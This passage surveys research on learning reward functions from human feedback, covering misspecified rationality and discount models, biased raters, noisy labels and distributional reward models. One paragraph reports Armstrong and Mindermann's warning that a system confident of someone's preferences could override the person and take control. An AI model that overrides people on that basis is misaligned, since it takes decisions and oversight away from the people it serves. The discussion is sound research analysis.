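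A wrong β is harmless here but harmful in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations for two reasons. Their algorithm had only five pieces of feedback, so a single mistake could dominate. It also considered only weights of a fixed overall size, while Skalse and Abate's algorithm can rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong β. The ten-vote example shows that unlimited data doesn't help if the algorithm can't rescale the rewards.

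### A slightly wrong discount factor

In the same 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that reward learning meets neither standard when it assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose someone can pay 1,000 for something that brings in 1,005 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later sum is worth 994.95 now, so the deal has a net value of −5.05, and at β = 1 the person almost always declines. An algorithm that knows the cost but assumes a factor of 0.98 infers from the same refusals that the later sum is 1,015.26. If a designer uses this learned reward with the correct factor of 0.99, the deal seems to be worth +5.10, and the system accepts it.

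Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the learned reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is wrong. Their distance is 0 when two reward functions put all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. They prove that the distance between the true and learned rewards can reach about 0.5 however small the error in the person's assumed discount factor or assumed beliefs about the effects of actions.

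These are worst cases, and the reversal above happens only when large payoffs nearly cancel. If the deal cost 1 and brought in 2, the same mistake would change its apparent value only from 0.98 to 1.00. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove the bad cases, as long as the true reward function isn't ruled out too.

The effect of a wrong model also depends on how the designer uses the learned reward. In the first example, a system that plans with 0.98 will decline the deal, as the person did, because the two errors cancel. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need the demonstrator's true preferences. The errors cause problems when the designer moves the reward to a new setting, or when the person's impatience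 was itself a mistake that the system shouldn't copy.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error, for noisy rationality and any other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. The simplest cause is near-indifference. Someone who picks A over B 50.5% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who does so 49.5% of the time, but their preferences are opposite. The distance used to measure error ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts this reversal as a total failure, even though a person who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing from getting the other option.

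This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound because the two rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is untrue in most real cases. Hong and colleagues also measure the ordinary distance between reward parameters. By that measure, two opposite reward functions count as close if all their values are small, and two that differ only in scale can be far apart. Each of their experiments had only one unknown number, so the learned reward could not include the large, cancelling payoffs that make a discount error dangerous.

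### Comparisons and neural reward models

The discount problem doesn't arise when a rater compares two finished answers and a reward model scores each as a whole, since there is no later step to discount. It could arise when people judge parts of a long task.

But comparisons often violate an assumption of Skalse and Abate's theorems, that some reward function reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. If each answer has a single score, the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C, and people's choices often don't fit this pattern. Suppose answers B and C are identical except for an obvious misspelling in C, while A is better than both in a way that raters often miss. They prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair gets the same number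 of votes, the Bradley–Terry model at β = 1 wrongly ranks B above A, with scores of 1.43 for B, 1.06 for A and 0 for C.

B comes first because the fit matches each answer's total share of wins, and B's easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More votes won't change this. Without the comparison between B and C, A would come first, so the learned order depends on which pairs the developer collected. A neural reward model that can score every answer separately would make the same mistake. Randomly reversed labels, by contrast, mostly shrink the gaps between scores, as Wu's experiments showed. An error rate that varies from pair to pair is more dangerous, even if it never reaches 50%.

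### Misjudging the options

An algorithm can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and Skalse and Abate summarise its effects as catastrophic in some cases.

Suppose a person values glass cups at 2, plastic cups at 1 and paper cups at 0, but all the glass cups are in the dishwasher. At β = 1, the person takes plastic 73% of the time and paper 27% of the time. A robot that wrongly assumes glass was available infers that glass is the worst of the three because the person never chooses it, and each further observation strengthens that inference.

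Leaving out an option does less damage under noisy rationality. If the person can choose any of the three cups but the robot's model includes only plastic and paper, having glass available doesn't change the odds of the person choosing plastic over paper. As long as the robot ignores the occasions when the person takes glass, it ranks the other two correctly but learns nothing about glass.

Demonstrations, corrections and rewritten answers can produce a wrong reward if the algorithm misjudges which options the person had. For example, a rater with two minutes to rewrite an answer can only produce a short one. An algorithm that treats every possible text as an option will learn a reward that favors short answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because the algorithm knows which options the rater was shown.

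### Is the person teaching or just acting?

People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose differently. A literal person does what they would do anyway, while a pedagogic person picks what best conveys what they want. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan examined what happens when a robot mistakes one for the other, and concluded that it is safer to assume a literal person.

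Suppose a person never makes mistakes, and a robot considers it equally likely that they like only red squares or like red and blue squares equally. A literal person who likes both colours steps on red half the time, whereas a teacher who likes both always steps on blue, because red would leave the robot in doubt.

If the robot sees a person step onto red, it gives "only red" a 67% probability if it assumes the person is literal, but is certain of it if it assumes the person is teaching, since a teacher who liked both colours would have chosen blue. If the person was just walking and likes both colours, the robot that assumed a teacher has ruled out the truth after one step. The opposite mistake only makes the robot too cautious. When a teacher who likes only red steps onto red, a robot that assumes a literal person thinks the right answer is more likely but isn't sure of it.

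## Can a bias be told apart from a preference?

Raters who keep choosing the longer answer may be overrating length, or they may like long answers. A designer who wants to correct their votes has to decide which, but the votes look the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot settle such questions from behaviour alone.

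### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R). An algorithm can observe only π and must infer R from it.

Take Sam, who presses the snooze button every morning. At least four explanations fit:

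| Explanation | What Sam wants | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | To get up on time | Gives in to whatever is pleasant now |
| Perfect rationality | Snoozing (1 for snoozing, 0 for getting up) | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect perversity | Not to snooze (−1 for snoozing, 0 for getting up) | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Habit | Nothing (0 for every action) | Follows a fixed rule: when the alarm rings, press snooze |

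These explanations predict the same behaviour but imply different ways to help. A system that models Sam as rational will leave Sam in bed, one that models Sam as perverse or weak-willed will try to get Sam up, and one that attributes the behaviour to habit has no reason to do anything.

Any behaviour can be explained as fully rational, because a reward function can give 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Behaviour doesn't rule out any other reward function either, since for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's policy π. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm already knows what the person would do in every situation. This problem is much worse than not knowing the scale of β, because rescaling the rewards keeps their order, while a different explanation of the same behaviour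 can reverse it.

Acting cautiously also can't guarantee the agent a small loss. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the first option with probability q, it loses 2(1 − q) on average when that option is the good one and 2q when it is the bad one. One of these is always at least 1, which is half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

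### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any explanation that fits into a program for the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such program. The habit explanation adds only a reward of 0 to that program, and the rational explanation adds only a short loop that looks for the highest reward, so both are about as short as an explanation can be. The true explanation is presumably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

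A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If the true explanation is 100 bits longer than the habit explanation, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. No observation can change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Even if the prior excluded these empty explanations, it couldn't be relied on to get the sign of the reward right. Negating both the true reward function and the planner, so that the planner seeks what it used to avoid, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only a few bits longer or shorter. A ten-bit difference would still make the shorter version a thousand times as probable as the other, but the shorter version isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

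Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time seems to penalise the rational explanation, which has to work out what the person would do separately for every possible action. But a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise the pattern and do the calculation only once. Someone might instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. An explanation can meet that requirement by treating the person as acting from habit in some situations and perfectly rationally in others.

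### What the theorem leaves open

Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single character long. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and support this with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full explanation has to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so any explanation depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The conjecture is plausible, but a short theory of human error could still exist. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the failure to find one so far is evidence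 for their conjecture, not proof of it.

The theorem also covers only algorithms that observe nothing but a person's behavior. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he will win. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. With a human Alice, we would first have to know which signals in her brain represent "chance of winning".

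None of this proves that reward learning fails. Noisy rationality with a positive β excludes the perverse Sam and the habitual Sam, because it assumes that people choose better options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption *normative*, since it defines what counts as a mistake. They point out that people must also rely on shared normative assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

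### Predicting people isn't enough

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, had made a similar argument informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an algorithm with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considered it wide open.

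A perfectly accurate model of a chess player reproduces the player's blunders, so it plays only as well as the player. Playing better requires identifying which moves were blunders, and making the model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve a model, does not help with that. Christiano concludes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

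In chess the goal is obvious, so mistakes are easy to identify. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can work in other narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that modelling how people depart from rationality is as hard as modelling human behaviour completely. He may be too pessimistic, since Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a rough model of a bias can help. But they specified the kind of bias in advance, and Christiano is asking where that knowledge comes from.

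### What could break the tie

The simplest source is what people say about themselves. If Sam says "I wish I got up earlier", this supports the weak-will explanation only if the algorithm assumes that Sam means it. Christiano's table already includes everything Sam would say, so without that assumption the sentence could be one more habit. The assumption is mild, and people make it all the time. A harder problem is that people's statements about their own values change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of the questions affected the answers, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A designer then has to decide which statement to trust. People also can't report biases they don't know they have, such as an unconscious taste for length.

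In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from an assumption from psychology called *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and memory. Acting out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An algorithm with this assumption would consider only planners that make good use of limited thought, which the researchers say may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

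Assuming resource rationality does seem to exclude the perverse explanation, that a person chooses the worst action by their own reward. Finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best, and choosing at random would be both easier and better. But the assumption doesn't exclude a person whose reward is 1 for whatever they do. Such a person never makes a mistake and needs no more thought than the behaviour itself takes, so the algorithm would also need limits on what people can want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered resource rationality. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

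The remaining option is to observe Sam on a task with a known reward. If Sam gets up when paid $10 for every early start, the perverse explanation fails for that task. To apply this result to other tasks, the designer has to assume that Sam wanted the money and plans the same way without payment.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what such assumptions can achieve. They wanted to avoid a fixed list of biases because assuming the wrong bias can be harmful. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that models only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

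One method trains a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs an action for every square. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards, keeping the other fixed, until the actions match the person's.

One method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. The other had no known rewards. It assumed that people are close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate a faultless planner. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

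The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in small grid worlds. Six chose without noise: a faultless planner, a naive and a sophisticated agent facing temptation, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would get by acting on the inferred rewards:

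| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes faultless choice | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with neither | 2.6% |

When the network had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, it learned almost nothing useful about the rewards but predicted behaviour well. On new maps, it correctly predicted 72% of the faultless agent's moves, compared with 64% or less for every other method in the table. Christiano described this failure, in which an accurate model of what someone does contains almost no information about what they want.

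Learning the planner raised the average by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with assuming noisy rationality, but much of the gain came from not having to know whether the demonstrator was noisy. A designer who knew only whether each agent was noisy, and assumed faultless choice for the six noise-free agents and noisy rationality for the other six, would have averaged 85.7%. This is less than 4 points below the better learned planner and less than 1 point below the other. The method with known rewards gained most on the two noisy agents prone to temptation, where it reached about 99%, compared with 75% to 77% when assuming noisy rationality.

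Using a neural network as the planner also lowered performance by about as much as learning the bias raised it. For the faultless agent, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned planners. The exact algorithm also beat both learned planners on every noise-free biased agent, even though it assumed no bias. But it scored below 10% on some of the noisy agents.

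Shah and colleagues conclude that designers will need to combine learning with known facts about human bias, at least until neural planners improve. Better networks would reduce approximation error, but the method would still need known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly optimal. The tests were also easy in that an agent could score well by finding the best square and staying there, even if the algorithm got the other rewards wrong. The tests used simulated agents rather than people, and each simulated agent provided 8,000 complete policies, far more than anyone could collect from a human.

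### Correcting people or overriding them

Suppose 73% of raters choose the longer answer B over answer A, and a designer subtracts the points that B supposedly gained from its length, so that A now has the higher learned reward. This correction gives raters the answers they wanted if length misled them, but if they like detail, it gives most of them what they voted against. Making no correction isn't neutral either, because misled raters will then get padding they don't want.

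In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that people have true preferences which biases can hide. They use an AI judge to lower the rationality parameter β for votes that look biased. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but argue that they intervene only where decades of psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. They also cite a study in which people sometimes preferred machines to act on the intention behind their words.

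Correcting a bias is easiest to defend when the error is provable. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then said she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Researchers can correct this error without knowing what the raters want. Impatience and loss aversion, which Horter and colleagues also mention as biases, are not provably errors. Someone who takes $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow may need the money today. And an experiment that finds a tendency in a group doesn't show that a particular person's vote was a mistake.

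Lowering β is milder than subtracting points because it reduces a vote's weight without reversing the vote, but it can still change the outcome. If the judge cuts the weight of the 73 votes for B to a fifth, they count as about 15, and A wins with 27.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme danger. If a system is confident that it knows what someone wants and that the person pursues it badly, it can do better by its own measure by overriding the person and taking control. Armstrong and Mindermann try to define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where their own choices lead to a large loss of reward. But under this definition, a system that merely fails to make someone more rational is also overriding them. They admit that the definition doesn't capture self-determination. A rule based only on reward can't represent Sam's wish to decide when to get up, even if Sam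 decides badly, unless that wish is part of the reward.

A reasonable test is to explain the correction to raters and see whether they accept it. If they change their vote after learning that B is just a padded version of A, correcting the original vote doesn't override their judgement. A rater who still prefers B probably likes something about it. This test relies on stated judgements, which have their own problems, but it lets raters decide what counts as a mistake.

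### When there is no single reward to recover

Both sides of this dispute assume that a person's choices come from a single reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either option to the other, yet may not find them equally good, because political freedom and material security have no common scale.

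An experiment can distinguish indifference between two options from the lack of a common scale for comparing them. Suppose people split evenly between staying and moving, and 95% prefer staying with an extra $500 to staying without it. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 95% will choose staying with the $500 over moving. If the options have no common scale, the split may hardly change. An algorithm restricted to a single reward function would have to treat this as an error, perhaps as insensitivity to money, although nobody has made a mistake.

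Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then chooses. This makes the question about length clearer. A rater who mistakes padding for thoroughness has made an error at the first stage, while one who recognises real thoroughness and gives it a lot of weight at the second has a preference. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that choices alone may not reveal enough about the separate values, and suggest also using language models' knowledge of words like "helpful".

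Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. The people affected should negotiate these standards. With a standard against padding, no one would have to work out whether each rater's liking for padded answers is a bias or a preference. But someone would still have to find out which standards people would agree to, and their answers may be biased too. Defenders of reward functions can also reply that a single number is compact and works well enough for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

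The hardest case is a constructed preference, which doesn't exist until someone asks. Suppose 70% of people choose a treatment when they hear its survival rate, and 40% when they hear its death rate. It isn't clear that either wording reveals a true preference that the other distorts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference is defensible. But the percentage depends on which contexts the designer includes. If half the questions use each wording, people choose the treatment 55% of the time, but if nine in ten mention death rates, they choose it 43% of the time, so the majority choice changes even though people's values haven't.

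For such questions, Christiano's "easy" problem may have no answer, even with a complete table of behaviour. He anticipated this and thought advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it. A designer can still ask which wording people would choose for themselves, or build a system that presents both and leaves the decision open.

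## Do better estimates of feedback quality produce better reward models?

Developers normally test a reward model on votes they held back from training. That test can't show whether a correction for bias worked, because the held-back votes contain the same bias. The invented raters who overrate length choose the worse answer 73% of the time. A reward model that copies them agrees with 73% of their new votes, while one that corrects the bias perfectly agrees with only 27%. A fair test needs a measure that doesn't depend on the raters, such as questions with known answers.

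### Lowering β for votes that look biased

Horter and colleagues used questions of this kind to test their proposal that an AI judge should set β for each vote. The judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is 1/2, and k sets how steeply β falls around that point. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. With those values, β falls from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5, so the formula is almost a step function.

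D describes the answer the rater chose, so two votes on the same question can get different values of β. In the Linda question, a vote for "bank teller and feminist" gets a low β, while a vote for "bank teller" keeps a high one.

The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, and BRU has 205 questions on eight. Both were made for testing language models. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the sound answer with one typical of the bias, then generated four preference labels, three for the biased answer and one for the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They then counted how often the trained Mistral-7B picked the sound answer to new questions.

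On CogBias, it did so 67.6% of the time. Mistral-7B scored 42.4% before this training, and about 2% after training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with a random β for each question. Guessing would score about 50%, since each question had two options.

The BRU result is much weaker because only 21 questions were left for testing. The model scored 49.2%, compared with about 41% before training and 9% to 10% with a fixed β. The gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of formulas, what seems to be the same method scored 54.6%, so a five-point difference on this test means little.

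The method also raised Qwen3-8B's CogBias score from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training on CogBias barely changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Why a separate β for each vote can reverse the result

Let g be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one. If the vote for the sound answer has rationality β₁ and each of the three votes against it has β₂, the total penalty is

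−log σ(β₁·g) − 3·log σ(−β₂·g)

where σ is the logistic curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β₁·σ(−β₁·g) = 3·β₂·σ(β₂·g)

With β₁ and β₂ both at 1, σ(g) must be 1/4, so the reward gap g is −1.1 and the biased answer gets the higher reward. Any other constant β only rescales the gap, to −2.2 at β = 0.5 and −11 at β = 0.1. A random β doesn't help, because on average it is the same for both sides. But if β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.1, the gap becomes about +1.7 and the sound answer gets the higher reward.

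More generally, the sound answer comes out ahead when the β values of the votes for it add up to more than those of the votes against it. With three biased votes to one sound vote, β₁ has to be more than three times β₂. With five to one, it has to be more than five times as large, and accuracy on CogBias did fall as the share of biased labels rose:

| Sound labels : biased labels | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
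|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, each side has the same number of votes, so the votes cancel and only the judge's scores can favour either answer. The judge gave the biased answer the higher score in 82.2% of validation pairs, almost exactly the trained model's accuracy. The model seems to have learned the judge's rankings, and adding more biased votes then made it follow them less. An obvious comparison would be a reward model trained on the judge's choices alone, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β.

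The formula is also no longer a model of human choice in the usual sense. With a gap of 1.7, it gives a vote for the sound answer a probability of 82% and a vote for the biased answer 46%. These add up to 128% rather than 100% because the judge sets β after seeing the vote. The method is better understood as a rule for weighting votes, and the fitted gap no longer predicts how often people would choose each answer.

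### How much depends on the judge

The judge for CogBias was a small language model that systematically scored some biases backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias, with known sound answers, to determine which scores to reverse. They also chose k and θ for accuracy on validation questions with known answers. A developer with ordinary preference data would first have to produce such answers, and would also need to know which bias each question might trigger.

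Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised in more than 85% of pairs, and by at most one point for the four that it recognised in less than 55%. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make the results worse. But the fixed-β model nearly always chose the biased answer, so on those four biases the trained model probably remained far worse than the untrained one.

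They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and report that the resulting β values still did more good than harm on average. For this test they recalculated β but did not train new models. A small average advantage wouldn't be enough to outweigh three biased votes on a question.

A program produced the labels, which is the largest gap in the evidence. For each question, it chose between a sound answer and a biased one, picking the biased one at a set rate. Real raters also make random mistakes, misread instructions and have their own tastes. If the judge mistakes a taste for a bias, the method will overrule the rater as effectively as it corrects a real bias, which is why it is accused of paternalism.

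### Setting β by the difficulty of the question

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) observe in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* that reward models often put too much weight on length and agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. They blame this largely on unreliable raters. Horter and colleagues describe the paper's method as lowering β for questions that seem hard to judge, based on signals such as the time a rater spent on the question or a model's prediction of its difficulty.

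Horter and colleagues tried a version of their formula that used only how likely the question was to trigger a bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. It scored 9.4% on BRU, slightly below the 9.9% for a fixed β. The algebra above explains why, since giving all four votes on a question the same β can change the size of the gap for that question but not its sign.

This is a harsh test of the idea, because most of the labels were biased on every question. A β that depends on difficulty can help when raters are right on easy questions and the reward model can apply what it learns from them to hard ones. Suppose raters choose a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one 90% of the time on easy questions but only 20% of the time on hard ones, and there are twice as many hard questions. The short answer then wins 43% of all votes, so a reward model that scores only accuracy and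 length, with β = 1 for every question, scores the long answer higher by 0.3. With β = 1 for easy questions and 0.1 for hard ones, it scores the short answer higher by 1.6.

The method therefore needs easy questions on which raters don't make the same error. If they prefer padding even when both answers are easy to check, lowering β on hard questions won't remove that preference.

### Assuming that some votes are wrong at random

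Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random is much simpler. It changes the choice formula to

P(A over B) = 0.9·σ(g) + 0.05

With the fixed rate, every vote has a probability of at least 5%, so a single vote can add at most 3.0 to the penalty. Under the plain formula at β = 1, a vote for an option scored 10 lower than the other adds 10. The fixed rate therefore stops a few mistakes on obvious questions from distorting the whole reward model.

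Assuming 10% random answers amounts to assuming that 5% of votes are reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for reversed votes in another way. If a fraction ε of votes is reversed at random, with ε below 1/2, they replace the usual penalty L with

[(1 − ε)·L(vote) − ε·L(reversed vote)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected penalty equals the penalty the votes would have without reversals. Suppose the true gap is 1 and 10% of votes are reversed. The better answer then gets 68% of the recorded votes instead of 73%. The usual penalty gives a gap of 0.78, while the corrected penalty gives 1. Label smoothing, a common alternative that treats each vote as only 90% certain, shrinks the gap further, to 0.61.

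In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the fraction of votes reversed. That is 1.6 times as much when 10% of votes are reversed and 25 times as much when 40% are.

The two approaches treat a vote that contradicts the reward model's scores very differently. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 5 and a new vote goes to B. The derivative of the penalty measures how strongly that vote reduces the gap. It is 0.99 for the plain penalty, but 0.11 for Christiano and colleagues' formula, since the vote is probably a mistake. For the corrected penalty, with ε at the equivalent 5%, it is 1.05. This correction increases the effect of every vote, right or wrong, and relies on most votes being correct.

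Chowdhury and colleagues tested their corrected penalty on film reviews. A program that detects positive writing supplied the true preferences, and they reversed 40% of them. They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. With the reversed labels, the corrected penalty scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the usual penalty 0.78.

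Another experiment applied direct preference optimization to real votes from HH-RLHF. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected penalty improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for the usual penalty. With GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24.3% and 22.2%. These gains are modest and reported without error margins. AI judges decided the wins, and they may share the raters' preference for longer answers, so the measure is not fully independent.

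*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also modifies direct preference optimization to handle reversed labels. It adds a parameter that controls how much each pair counts, which may need retuning for each new dataset.

Correcting for random errors can make a systematic error worse. The raters who overrate length choose the better answer 27% of the time at β = 1. An algorithm that assumes 10% random reversals corrects this figure to 21%, which moves its estimate of the gap from −1 to −1.3, further from the correct value of +1. Random reversals mostly shrink the gaps, as in Wu's experiments, so correcting for them can't fix a wrong order.

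### Hidden differences between raters

Votes may also conflict because they were cast for different purposes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income, a bias, or the instructions the rater received.

They prove that ordinary preference learning handles hidden context with a voting rule called the Borda count. If every pair of answers gets the same number of votes, the answer with the highest average chance of beating another answer gets the highest reward. In the earlier example, this rule put answer B ahead of A because B easily beat a misspelt copy of itself.

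The Borda count does not measure how much an answer matters to each person. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students, most of them from wealthy families, on university admissions. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about a grant for poor students, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of votes go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

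They propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of rewards. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every answer. A large spread warns the developer that votes on an answer conflict.

The researchers ran a test with real votes from the HH-RLHF dataset. Raters picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model was given no information about which instructions applied. The researchers measured how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

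An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. The two distributional versions preferred it more often, in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, when they scored each answer by the mean of its distribution. Scoring by the 1st percentile instead cut those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Under that rule, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2. Accuracy on helpfulness votes fell slightly, from 68.2% for the ordinary model to between 66% and 67%.

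The benefit therefore came from avoiding answers with conflicting votes. This helps with jailbreaks, but it wouldn't help the poorer students, because mentioning the grant still has a worst case of −1, while leaving it out has a worst case of 0. The method also can't detect a bias that all raters share, such as overrating length to the same degree, because their votes don't conflict.

### Prospect theory in the training objective

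Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take a different approach to human bias. They train a language model directly on answers marked good or bad, without a reward model, and borrow the shape of their objective from prospect theory. The value of a good answer is

λ·σ(c·(r − z))

Here r measures how much more likely the model has become to write this answer since training began, z is a reference point, and c and λ are constants. For a bad answer, r and z swap places. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, much as people in prospect theory become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow.

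Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. KTO doesn't model this loss aversion by default, because it gives good and bad answers the same weight. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made bad answers count twice as much, the trained model's score fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics problems and from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, though programming improved slightly. KTO's results are therefore poor evidence that modelling loss aversion helps. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles with money.

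With the default weights, KTO still scores 53.5% in mathematics, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimization on the same data. Mathematics has checkable answers, so this score doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. But the training labels came from an AI system, so the gain doesn't come from correcting human bias. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human feedback, GPT-4 rated KTO's answers above reference answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for direct preference optimization. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points at 90% confidence.

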